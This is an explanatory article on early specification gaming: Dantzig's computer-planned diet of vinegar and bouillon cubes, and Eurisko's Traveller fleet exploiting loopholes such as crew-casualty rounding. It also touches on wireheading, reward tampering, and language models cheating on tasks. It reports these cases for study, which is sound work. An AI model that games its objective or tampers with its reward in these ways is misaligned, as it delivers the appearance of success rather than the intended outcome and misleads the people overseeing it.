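# Early observations of specification gaming in AI before deep reinforcement learning

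## What is specification gaming, and which early systems showed it?

Specification gaming happens when a system scores well on the objective its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. The objective is the quantity the system maximises or minimises, such as a cost, reward, fitness or rating. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind, defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

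Researchers ran into specification gaming in diet calculations in the early 1950s, in an AI discovery program in the early 1980s, and in both reinforcement learning and simulated evolution in the 1990s. Most of the examples people usually cite are more recent. They come from deep reinforcement learning, which combines trial-and-error learning with many-layered neural networks and became popular in the mid-2010s, or from the language models that followed.

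### Three ways to game an objective

Suppose a school wants its pupils to read more, so it offers a prize to whoever borrows the most library books in a term. One pupil borrows a stack of picture books every morning, returns them unopened at lunch, and wins the prize without breaking the rules.

Her method exploits a badly written objective. The school counted loans because they usually go along with reading, but that stopped being true as soon as somebody tried hard to win. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list this among the general causes of the problem. Economists call it Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach and so could earn its reward by pouring the bleach down the drain.

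Now suppose the library's computer counts every renewal as a new loan. A boy who finds this out renews one book forty times. He has exploited a flaw in the system that applies the rule, much as an AI might exploit a bug in a simulator or a gap in a game's rule book. A third child gets hold of the librarian's password and types in a total of 900, altering the score itself without borrowing anything.

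AI researchers call altering the score "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the term to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected food. "Reward tampering" is a later name for much the same thing.

These three problems are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A badly written objective needs rewriting, while a simulator bug needs a bug fix or a new rule. A better objective does not help much against tampering, because the system bypasses it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) recommends strengthening the software and hardware that compute the reward.

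The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The renewal trick may have been a fault in the computer, or the school may have defined "loan" carelessly. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide the 26 anecdotes from modern machine learning in *AI Finds A Way* into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but they concede that the line is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Krakovna and colleagues treat a simulator bug as a wrong assumption by the designer, most likely one the designer never thought about.

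Gaming can be hard to distinguish from a good solution. People use optimisation partly because they hope it will surprise them. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, expert onlookers thought it might be a mistake, but it helped win the game. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues place that move and outright gaming on one spectrum, and admit they have no objective way to tell them apart. Krakovna's earlier list of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), applies the label only to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. In practice the verdict depends on what the designer wanted, which the designer often never wrote down, so cases from 1952 or 1981 are hard to judge.

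Unlike the children in the library story, who know what the school wants and ignore it, a program has only its objective. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters and did not try to complete the game. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable and were simply maximising the feedback they got. This applies even more strongly to the much simpler systems of earlier decades.

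### Four kinds of system

The early cases come from four kinds of program, which differ in what they optimise and in who wrote the objective. Both differences matter when explaining what went wrong.

A linear program is more a mathematical problem than a system. The problem is to choose amounts x₁, x₂, … xₙ that make a weighted sum c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ as small (or as large) as possible, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, such as a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ b. In a diet problem, each x is the quantity of one food, each c is its price, each a is the amount of some nutrient in a unit of that food, and b is the daily requirement. The analyst writes both the objective and the constraints, and a standard procedure then finds the best answer without learning or trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that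 a poorer one would miss. In that narrow sense, a linear program is a very strong optimiser, because its answer is exactly optimal. If no constraint caps the quantity of a food, that answer can include an unreasonably large amount of it.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko at Stanford University to discover heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases." Eurisko stored its heuristics as data, in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could propose new concepts, change existing ones, or rewrite another heuristic. Each concept and heuristic had a Worth, a number from 0 to 1000 that recorded how useful it had been and guided the program's effort. It is unclear who set the objective, because Lenat supplied the starting ratings and the first rules for revising them, and the program made later changes itself. Since the heuristics could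 change the ratings used to judge them, those ratings were open to tampering. When Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a war game, the standard of success came from outside, in rules written by the game's publisher.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Dharna and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that has to put away a mug: it gets positive rewards for bringing the mug nearer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and learning means changing the policy so that the rewards add up to more over time. Most versions count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is then

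r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on.

This can go wrong. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal, which gives a reward of 20 on the tenth step and ends the task. At the start, that reward is worth 20 × 0.9⁹, or about 7.7. If the agent can instead move in a circle and collect a reward of 1 at every step forever, that is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Circling is therefore the better policy, and an agent that learns to circle has learned correctly. The person who wrote the reward function, usually the researcher running the experiment, may not have noticed that the agent could do this.

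Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalized the general problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every state has a true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A "corruption function" turns true rewards into observed ones, and gaming of any of the three kinds appears as a state where the observed reward is high and the true reward is low. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an ideal agent that knew everything about the environment. Their first theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. An agent therefore cannot tell from the rewards alone which ones are corrupt, and needs another source of information.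 In the early cases, that source was mostly a person who looked at the result and found it absurd.

Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of candidate solutions at once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reduces the idea to three ingredients: replication, variation and selection. The program copies a candidate's "genome" (a data structure) and makes random changes to the copy (mutation). A fitness function scores each candidate, the high scorers become the parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats. By writing the fitness function, the researcher decides which candidates reproduce, much as a horse breeder decides which horses to breed. An obvious fitness function for evolving a legged robot's walking gait is the distance the robot covers before it falls over. Some experiments have no fitness function, and digital organisms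 compete for memory or processor time. The term "gaming" is hard to apply to these experiments because the researcher hasn't specified a goal.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) attributes reward hacking in evolutionary computation to incomplete or incorrect fitness functions, and treats it as one form of a problem shared with machine learning. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes under four headings, two of which match kinds of gaming fairly closely. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers badly written objectives, and "unintended debugging" covers the exploitation of software and hardware bugs.

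Lehman and colleagues gathered the evolutionary stories by sending a call to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Most such surprises had circulated only by word of mouth, which the collectors call prone to error and loss. The published accounts are first-hand, but they are also a "greatest hits" selection, chosen because they are striking. They are therefore good evidence that the behaviour occurred in many places, but not of how often it occurred.

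### The cases in order

- 1945: the economist George Stigler publishes the problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet.
- Early 1950s: the mathematician George Dantzig has a computer plan his own diet by linear programming.
- 1981 and 1982: Lenat enters fleets designed with Eurisko in a war-game tournament.
- Early 1980s: a Eurisko heuristic takes credit for discoveries that other heuristics made.
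- 1980s: researchers on John Holland's classifier systems, another family of rule-learning programs, deal with unearned credit.
- 1994: Karl Sims publishes his work on evolving virtual creatures.
- 1998: Robert Feldt evolves software for bringing landing aircraft to a stop.
- 1998: Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm train a simulated cyclist by reinforcement learning.
- 1999: Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell work out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.
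- 2002: Jon Bird and Paul Layzell report on an evolved electronic circuit.
- About 2009 to 2013: the developers of GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving patches, find loopholes in their tests.

### When the names appeared

Neither "reward hacking" nor "specification gaming" was in general use when these people did their work. A partial precedent for "reward hacking" appears in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which Everitt and colleagues cite for the phrase. The passage discusses AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and considers the possibility that it "may directly hack into its reward feedback". Hutter uses "hack" as a verb here, and it refers only to altering the score.

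The term "reward hacking" got its broad modern meaning in June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues made "avoiding reward hacking" one of their five research problems. They described it as a generalisation of wireheading that covers any easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent. Somebody may well have used the phrase in this sense before them, but later papers cite their definition. They also applied the term to earlier work, including an evolved circuit from the research literature of the early 2000s.

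"Reward gaming" was an intermediate name for a while. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used it for one of the problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* used "reward gaming" for exploiting a misspecified reward function, "reward tampering" for interfering with the function's computation, and "reward hacking" for both.

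The term "specification gaming" seems to date from 2 April 2018, when Krakovna posted her list of examples, though someone may have used it earlier. Her post applies the term both to reinforcement learning agents that hack a reward function and to evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function. This breadth makes it a better label than "reward hacking" for the early examples, since a linear program has no reward to hack. Many writers, including Dharna and colleagues, now treat the two terms as equivalent.

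Usage has since become looser. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two things now called reward hacking. In one, training reinforces behaviour that scores well on a faulty reward function. In the other, a trained language model cheats on a task that a user has described in words, which can happen even if its training rewards were sound. The early cases are all closer to the first kind, because the diet calculation, the evolved creature and the simulated cyclist each exploited the quantity that the program was optimising.

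## Why did the first computer-planned diets recommend vinegar and bouillon cubes?

In 1945 the economist George Stigler tried to find the cheapest adequate diet. He took retail prices for 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and daily minimums for nine nutrients, including 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 75 milligrams of vitamin C, from a 1943 National Research Council report. Meeting all nine minimums at the lowest total cost is a linear program with 77 variables and nine constraints.

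Nobody yet had a general way to solve such a problem, and Stigler complained that "there does not appear to be any direct method". Instead, whenever he could combine several foods into a mixture that beat another food in every respect, he eliminated that food, which left nine. He then worked out the diet by trial and error. His diet for August 1939 cost $39.93 a year and had five ingredients. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) lists them as 370 pounds of wheat flour, 57 cans of evaporated milk, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans.

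Stigler wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". He noted that dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much, and attributed the difference to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He wanted to know the price of nutrition alone, apart from everything else people want from a meal.

Two years later Stigler's figures became a test for the simplex method, George Dantzig's new procedure for solving linear programs. Dantzig described the test in a 1990 essay, "The Diet Problem", quoted at length on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards divided the 77 columns of figures among nine clerks with desk calculators, who took about 120 man-days to find the true minimum, $39.69. Stigler's guess had been 24 cents too high. By 1953 an IBM 701 computer could solve the problem and print the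 answer in 12 minutes, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000).

### Dantzig goes on a diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use RAND's IBM 701 computer to plan his meals. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, because he and Dantzig solved models to produce schedules for other people to follow.

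Stigler's model needed some changes. Dantzig wanted more variety, so he had data on over 500 foods punched onto cards. He limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day. He also replaced the objective, because he had no interest in saving money and his trouble with diets was that they left him hungry. He would maximise the feeling of being full. A linear program needs a number for each food, and after much thought he settled on the food's weight minus the weight of the water in it. If xᵢ is the amount of food i, wᵢ its weight per unit and hᵢ the weight of water in that unit, the computer had to maximise

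(w₁ − h₁)x₁ + (w₂ − h₂)x₂ + … + (wₙ − hₙ)xₙ

subject to the calorie limit and the nutritional minimums.

Dantzig told his wife Anne that he would eat whatever the computer recommended, starting with that night's supper. Most of the first menu was odd but conceivable, but it also included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so its entire weight counted as filling in the objective. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

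The next day's menu looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor answered that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day. He wrote that this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

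The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered to buy finely milled bran and allow him a couple of cupfuls. He put an upper bound on bran. The following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Dantzig supposed that the two must have similar nutritional contents. Anne then lost patience, took some ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

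Dantzig's account is first-hand, but he wrote it almost forty years afterwards and clearly enjoyed telling it. Other versions differ. *Optimized Diet*, a section of a textbook on linear programming, describes "several liters of vinegar" followed by about 200 bouillon cubes, leaves out the bran and molasses, and calls it a story "whose truth is not entirely out of the question". *A Review of the Use of Linear Programming to Optimize Diets* (van Dooren, 2018) says Dantzig had a database of 50 foods, a tenth of the number he gave himself.

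Some of Dantzig's quantities are also hard to reconcile with his calorie limit. Five hundred gallons of vinegar within 1,500 calories allows only three calories a gallon, but real vinegar has about three calories a tablespoon. The data source was wrong about the water, so it may have been wrong about the calories too. The molasses is harder to explain, because Stigler's price and nutrient table, which Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* reproduces, implies roughly 2,200 calories in two pounds, which is over the limit. The exact amounts are probably unreliable, but the mechanism is much more believable because anyone can reproduce it with a few foods.

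### Why the answers are so extreme

Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, start their students on two foods, black beans and butternut squash. A serving of beans costs 36 cents and a serving of squash 51 cents. A 30-year-old woman needs at least 18 milligrams of iron a day and 700 micrograms of vitamin A. Beans have 2.71 milligrams of iron per serving and practically no vitamin A, while squash has 0.98 milligrams of iron and 745 micrograms of vitamin A. With x servings of beans and y of squash, and considering only the minimums, the problem is

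minimise 0.36x + 0.51y
subject to 2.71x + 0.98y ≥ 18, 745y ≥ 700, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph with x and y as the axes, each constraint is a straight line with the permitted diets on one side of it. Together the lines mark out the feasible region, which has straight edges. Diets of equal cost also lie on a straight line. Lowering the cost moves that line towards the origin, and the last feasible point it touches is a corner of the region. (If the cost line is parallel to an edge, every diet on that edge may be equally cheap, including those at its corners.) Here the cheapest diet is at the corner with 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75 a day.

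That diet supplies 878 of the 2,330 calories the woman needs. The problem has no calorie constraint, so she would slowly starve on the cheapest diet that satisfies it. When Wallingford and Masters add an energy requirement, they find that beans and squash cannot meet it without exceeding the safe maximum for iron. They then include corn flour, and the optimal diet becomes 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash.

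The same geometry holds with 77 foods, and it limits how many foods an optimal diet needs. With n foods and m nutrient requirements, a corner is a point where n of the constraints hold exactly. The constraints are the m nutrient requirements and the n rules that no food can have a negative quantity. At most m of the exact constraints can be nutrient requirements, so at least n − m must be rules against negative quantities, and each of those sets a food to zero. Therefore, if the problem has an optimum, some optimal diet uses at most m foods. In Stigler's problem, an optimal diet can leave out at least 68 of the 77 foods.

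A modern run of his data fits this. Google's solution costs $39.66 and uses wheat flour, beef liver, cabbage, spinach and navy beans, leaving the other 72 foods at zero. Exactly five nutrients are at their minimums: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. The rest exceed their minimums, iron by a factor of five. At Stigler's price for navy beans, the diet includes a little over a pound of dried beans a day.

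Corners explain why there are so few foods, but the absurd quantities have more to do with the objective being linear, which means that the thousandth unit of a food counts exactly as much as the first. People tire of eating the same food, but Dantzig's objective didn't account for boredom or disgust. If the calorie limit had been his only constraint, the best diet would have consisted entirely of whichever food had the most dry weight per calorie. The nutritional minimums forced in some other foods, presumably the "conceivable" part of each menu, and the remaining calories went to the food with the best ratio. Once he removed or capped that food, the food with the next-best ratio took its place. If a food had dry weight but no calories, the objective could have grown forever and the problem would have had no optimum.

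*Optimized Diet* has a good example of what one missing limit does. A restaurant owner must add vegetables to each dish to satisfy a nutrition inspector. The available vegetables are carrots, white cabbage and a stock of pickled cucumbers from the cellar.

| | Carrot | Cabbage | Pickled cucumber | Required per dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A (mg per kg) | 35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 mg |
| Vitamin C (mg per kg) | 60 | 300 | 10 | 15 mg |
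| Fibre (g per kg) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 4 g |
| Price (€ per kg) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 | |

The cheapest solution adds 9.5 grams of carrot, 38 grams of cabbage and 290 grams of pickled cucumber to every dish, for 7 cents. It uses so much cucumber because a gram of fibre costs only 1.5 cents from cucumber, compared with 2.5 cents from carrot or cabbage. The cucumber's price is so low because it is a bookkeeping value for stock that is unlikely to sell. According to the textbook, the dish probably wouldn't pass another inspection, and a real model would need a maximum for cucumber.

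If the maximum is 50 grams of cucumber, the cucumber supplies half a gram of fibre, and carrot and cabbage have to supply the other 3.5 grams. The cost is 0.05 × €0.15 for the cucumber plus 3.5 × €0.025 for the rest, or 9.5 cents. Since carrot and cabbage fibre cost the same, every dish along one edge has this same cost. The dishes range from 11 grams of carrot and 158 of cabbage at one end to 97 grams of carrot and 29 of cabbage at the other. Either would look normal on a plate. The extra constraint made the dish acceptable and raised its price by about a third.

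### Paying for palatability

Early diet models often set only minimums, and only for a few nutrients. Wallingford and Masters say this is why the models' solutions contained extreme quantities of a few foods. Their classroom model has 21 lower bounds and 16 upper bounds, but nutrient limits alone do not produce a menu that anybody would choose.

Victor Smith of Michigan State University worked on this in a 1959 paper on palatable diets and a 1963 book, whose results Locks summarises. Smith's smallest model produced a diet of six foods for a family of three at 1955 prices: milk, margarine, carrots, potatoes, ham butts and flour. The diet cost 33.6 cents per person per day. To account for taste, his largest model required minimum quantities of 41 foods that at least 90 per cent of the families in a spending survey had consumed. The resulting diet had 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents, 56 per cent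 more. Smith used the term "Stigler gap" for the difference between the cost of subsistence and the cost of a diet people would like.

Locks measured the gap again with 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. His subsistence diet had minimums for 11 nutrients, maximums for nearly all of them, and a cap on each food of 90 servings a month, or one per meal. It cost 51.8 cents a day and included white and brown sugar at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every meal, because sugar was a cheap way to reach the calorie minimum. The cap prevented anything like 200 bouillon cubes, but the diet reached it for several foods.

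For the second diet, Locks added rules of the kind a dietician would use. They set a minimum number of meals between servings of each food, so a food that needed an eight-meal gap could appear at most ten times a month. The month's menu had to include at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish and no more than four candy bars. Breakfast cereal had to come with milk, and fish with tartar sauce. The new diet had 68 foods and cost $1.15 a day, a little over twice as much as the first, in line with what Stigler had observed about dieticians in 1945. Locks's two nutrition consultants thought it relatively good.

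Of those 68 foods, 56 were at their upper limits, which is roughly what the corner argument would lead us to expect. When foods have caps, a corner can include any number of foods at their caps, and the number of other constraints limits only how many foods can be strictly between zero and the cap. Locks required whole servings, so the theorem applies only roughly. The variety in the menu came almost entirely from the caps, because the program filled each cheap food to its limit and then moved on to the next, much as Dantzig's had moved from bran to molasses.

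The solution of a linear program includes an estimate of how much each cap adds to the cost of the diet. In an example from the NEOS Guide, an online introduction to optimisation, a diet of corn, milk and bread with at most ten servings of each costs $3.15 and uses the full ten servings of milk and bread. Raising the caps on milk and bread to eleven lowers the cost to $2.99 and removes the corn. A menu planner can use such figures to decide whether added variety is worth the money.

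Joseph Balintfy, who worked on hospital menus, avoided part of the problem by having the computer choose among dishes such as omelettes, roasts and casseroles. Each dish followed a recipe that a person had already written, so the computer couldn't prescribe hundreds of bouillon cubes. His system, CAMP, also limited repetition and let staff change a menu and re-optimise the rest. *A Mathematical Programming System for Food Management Applications* reports that it cut food service costs by 10 to 15 per cent in the first four hospitals while meeting the prescribed standards of nutrition and acceptability. Published reports from other institutions gave savings of 5 to 34 per cent. These savings are consistent with Locks's result that palatability doubles the cost of a diet, because Locks compared his palatable menu with a minimum-cost diet that no one would eat, while the hospitals compared theirs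 with the menus their own planners had been serving.

Balintfy later changed the objective as well. In *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* he maximised people's preference for their food within a budget, and made preference depend on how often they ate each food and how much of it they had. This required nonlinear programming, and it let the model represent people liking a food less the more of it they had, which Dantzig's model could not do. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) also rejects least cost as the objective for most human diets, because it "leads to diets which are unpalatable". Other researchers start from what a person already eats and look for the smallest changes that meet the nutritional targets.

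Van Dooren, who reviewed 52 studies, recommends acceptability constraints but finds that no study has settled how to calculate acceptability. More recent work tries to learn it from data. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) uses simulated opinions to fit a palatability constraint for the UN World Food Programme's food baskets, and keeps the solution inside a "trust region" close to baskets in the data. This is a sensible precaution, because a learned score can be wrong, especially about baskets unlike any in the data, and an unrestricted optimiser might well choose an unpalatable basket that scores well. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) takes up the same problem and requires a palatability score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

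### Was this specification gaming?

Stigler's diet is a poor example of specification gaming. He asked for the cheapest adequate diet, got something close to it, and said in print that it was not a menu. Dantzig's diet is a better example because he meant to eat it. He wanted to feel full on 1,500 calories and got a solution that scored extremely well on his measure of fullness but was useless as a meal. This easily fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require learning or cunning.

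A more interesting argument for the label concerns errors in the data. A table of 500 foods from the early 1950s probably contained many mistakes, most of which would have done no harm. A food that looked less filling than it was, for example, would have stayed out of the diet. The mistake about vinegar made it look extremely filling, so it dominated the diet. A person reading down the table might easily have missed that line. Optimisation favours errors that raise the score, even when the procedure is simple arithmetic, and in that respect the vinegar resembles the simulator bugs that evolutionary algorithms later found.

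The argument against calling this specification gaming is that it was ordinary debugging. Locks, an operations researcher, argued in 1980 that a fully specified linear program gives a bad answer only when somebody has made a mistake in the model or the data. On that view, Dantzig found and fixed two mistakes, a wrong entry for vinegar and a missing limit on salt. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of a region the analyst has defined, and it cannot violate a written constraint. It doesn't try out behaviours or learn which ones work best. Any other correct method would have reached the same optimum, or one that tied with it, so saying that the simplex method "gamed" the diet attributes a property of the problem to the solver.

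Which reading is right depends on whether "gaming" refers to a kind of result or a kind of process. Dantzig's diet fits the first meaning, and the bouillon fits it better than the vinegar because everyone knew about the salt limit but nobody had thought to write it down. The diet fits the second meaning badly, and a modeller could reasonably object to the term. The sequence of menus is also inconclusive. Each repair led to another bad answer, as one would expect if the objective itself was at fault, but the answers were also becoming less absurd, from 500 gallons of vinegar to two pounds of molasses. A few more limits might have produced something edible, but Anne Dantzig ended the experiment before they could be tried.

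## How did Eurisko exploit the rules of a war game?

Game Designers' Workshop (GDW) published the science-fiction game Traveller and ran tournaments for one branch of it, the Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fought in knockout rounds. Over the July 4 weekend of 1981, Douglas Lenat entered a fleet he had designed with Eurisko in the tournament in San Mateo, California, and won all six rounds. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that he had never played the game before.

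The rules filled three booklets, about 200 pages, and almost every choice involved a trade-off. Thicker armour, for example, protected a ship but made it heavier and less agile. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the main source for the story, that the game suited his program because most battles were tactically trivial, so the designs of the two fleets decided them, and there were far too many designs to check one by one. A ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 possible values each, so there were roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, which allowed something like 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ fleets, although many of these would have broken the rules.

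GDW's designers had built a detailed linear programming model of the game. After running it, they were convinced that the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships, and most players brought something similar. But some of Traveller's rules used rounding, which a linear program's weighted sums represent badly.

### Learning from simulated battles

Lenat first described the game to Eurisko by adding 146 concepts by hand, including armour, agility, several kinds of weapon, and the general idea of playing a game. Each concept was a record about half a page long. The energy gun's record, for instance, pointed to tables of the gun's chances of hitting a target and had a Worth of 500. After many simulated battles, its Worth had fallen to 100. A ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so fleets that relied on them kept losing.

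The program worked in a cycle:

1. It changed an existing fleet, for example by altering the number of ships, their size or their weapons, and discarded any result that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. If one side's advantage kept growing, it could project a winner without playing to the end, and if the two sides' strengths hardly changed, it could project a draw.
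3. It compared the winner with the loser and isolated the differences, which often came down to the design of one or two types of ship.
4. It framed many general rules, any one of which would have favoured the winner, and tested them against its records of earlier battles.
5. It used the surviving rules to constrain the next round of changes.

Suppose the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour. Either of two rules, "more ships are better" or "more armour is better", could explain the win. If the results of earlier battles fit both rules, Eurisko designed new fleets that followed one and violated the other, and simulated more battles. When fleet A beat fleet B, B beat C, and C beat A, the program kept all three at a slightly lower rating and tried a very different design next.

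The changes were random at first, but the program soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped. It also found a broader heuristic that the right choice in this game was almost always near an extreme but not at it. The final ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and the fleet had 96 ships, when the limit, according to Lenat, was 100.

Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. Lenat estimated the computing time at roughly 500 hours in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), and by the time he wrote *EURISKO*, after a second tournament, the total had reached 1,300 hours. Ten thousand battles in 500 hours would average three minutes each, which is plausible.

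Lenat supplied the starting fleet, 20 large ships much like everybody else's. He also helped select the heuristics, which had to do well in the simulator and meet his approval. He ran the program overnight on one or more Xerox Lisp machines, and each morning he read the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the importance of the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of computer time. The 60/40 split is an impression, since he reports no run in which Eurisko worked without him, but it gives Eurisko less credit than many later versions of the story do.

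### The fleet of 1981

Traveller players still circulate a listing of the winning fleet. collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted it to a forum with notes on what each class of ship was for, and other players added corrections:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Heavily armoured ship with many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Tanker and tender |
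| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a large gun for killing big ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Carries a particle accelerator for killing small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Small, agile "lifeboat" that is very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter with no agility and no obvious use |

Eighty-nine of the 96 ships had hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap and added to their armour. The missile batteries were also good value because the rules gave them unlimited free ammunition. Most of the ships also carried a single laser whose purpose was to be hit. Lenat explains that under the game's damage rules, a useless weapon could absorb a hit that might otherwise have destroyed a useful one.

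Lenat gives the figures for a typical battle against 20 large ships. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent sank about 15 of Lenat's ships and lost about 5, leaving Lenat with 81 ships against 15. After the second exchange it was 70 against 11, and after two more, 46 against 1. The fifth exchange sank the opponent's last ship.

The opponent's 20 large ships were individually much deadlier, sinking 15 of Lenat's 96 ships while losing only 5. But the opponent lost a quarter of its fleet and Lenat lost less than a sixth of his, so the opponent's firepower shrank faster and the gap widened with each exchange.

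Lenat lost half his fleet in a battle like this. In a real war such losses would add up, but the organisers restored each winner's fleet to its original state before the next round, so winning with 46 ships left was as good as winning with 96. Few of his battles can have lasted that long. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and the next few gave up during the first or second exchange of fire.

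Eurisko discovered the lifeboat by accident in the simulator. An otherwise awful fleet included a tiny, very agile ship with no armour, and once the rest of the fleet was gone, the enemy's weapons could not hit it, so the battle could never end. Eurisko made it a rule to include one such ship in every fleet, then searched for something that could destroy it in case an opponent had the same idea. The result was a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. Any normal warship would have destroyed it quickly, and its weapon was useless against heavy armour but easy to aim.

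None of these specialist ships mattered until the final. Lenat's opponent in that battle had also brought slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so the outcome was less certain. Lenat pointed out that if he started to lose, he could leave only his fast ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and begin the battle again. He could repeat this until he was winning, and then fight to the end. The opponent had no fast ships and nothing that could destroy one. He did a few calculations and surrendered.

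### Loopholes in the rule book

The clearest loophole was in the casualty rule. When a ship took a "crew hit", its crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100 and a crew of 82 became 10.

If a ship needs 99 people to run it and carries exactly 99, one crew hit leaves 10 and cripples it. Carrying 100 doesn't help, because the largest power of ten smaller than 100 is also 10. But with 101 aboard, a hit leaves 100, which is still enough to run the ship. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first crew hit didn't affect their ability to fight. A second hit would have reduced the crew from 100 to 10. The rule was presumably meant to represent casualties without much bookkeeping, and it was reasonable as long as nobody chose a crew size with the rounding in mind.

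*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a companion paper in the same journal volume, describes two other tricks. Both involved a general heuristic of using one thing as both inputs to an operation that takes two inputs of the same kind. Applied to multiplication, it turns x × y into squaring, x × x. In Traveller, fighters normally travelled to a battle inside a carrier, and the heuristic led to the idea of making each fighter its own carrier. Each fighter got just enough equipment to transport and launch itself, and dropped that equipment once it was under way. Eurisko had first found this tactic more or less by accident and had not rated it highly.

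The second trick was to use warships as fuel tenders. Lenat says the rules required each fleet to keep a certain fraction of its tonnage away from the fighting as tenders. If the tenders were warships, they could change places with damaged ships from the front line. The rules explicitly allowed this exchange, but other players had used it only when they had little left except tenders.

The designs also used drop tanks, external fuel tanks that a ship could discard before fighting. The 75 main ships had an agility of 1 with the tanks attached and 2 without them. A ship that dropped its tanks might be stranded afterward, but the tournament did not cover what happened after a battle.

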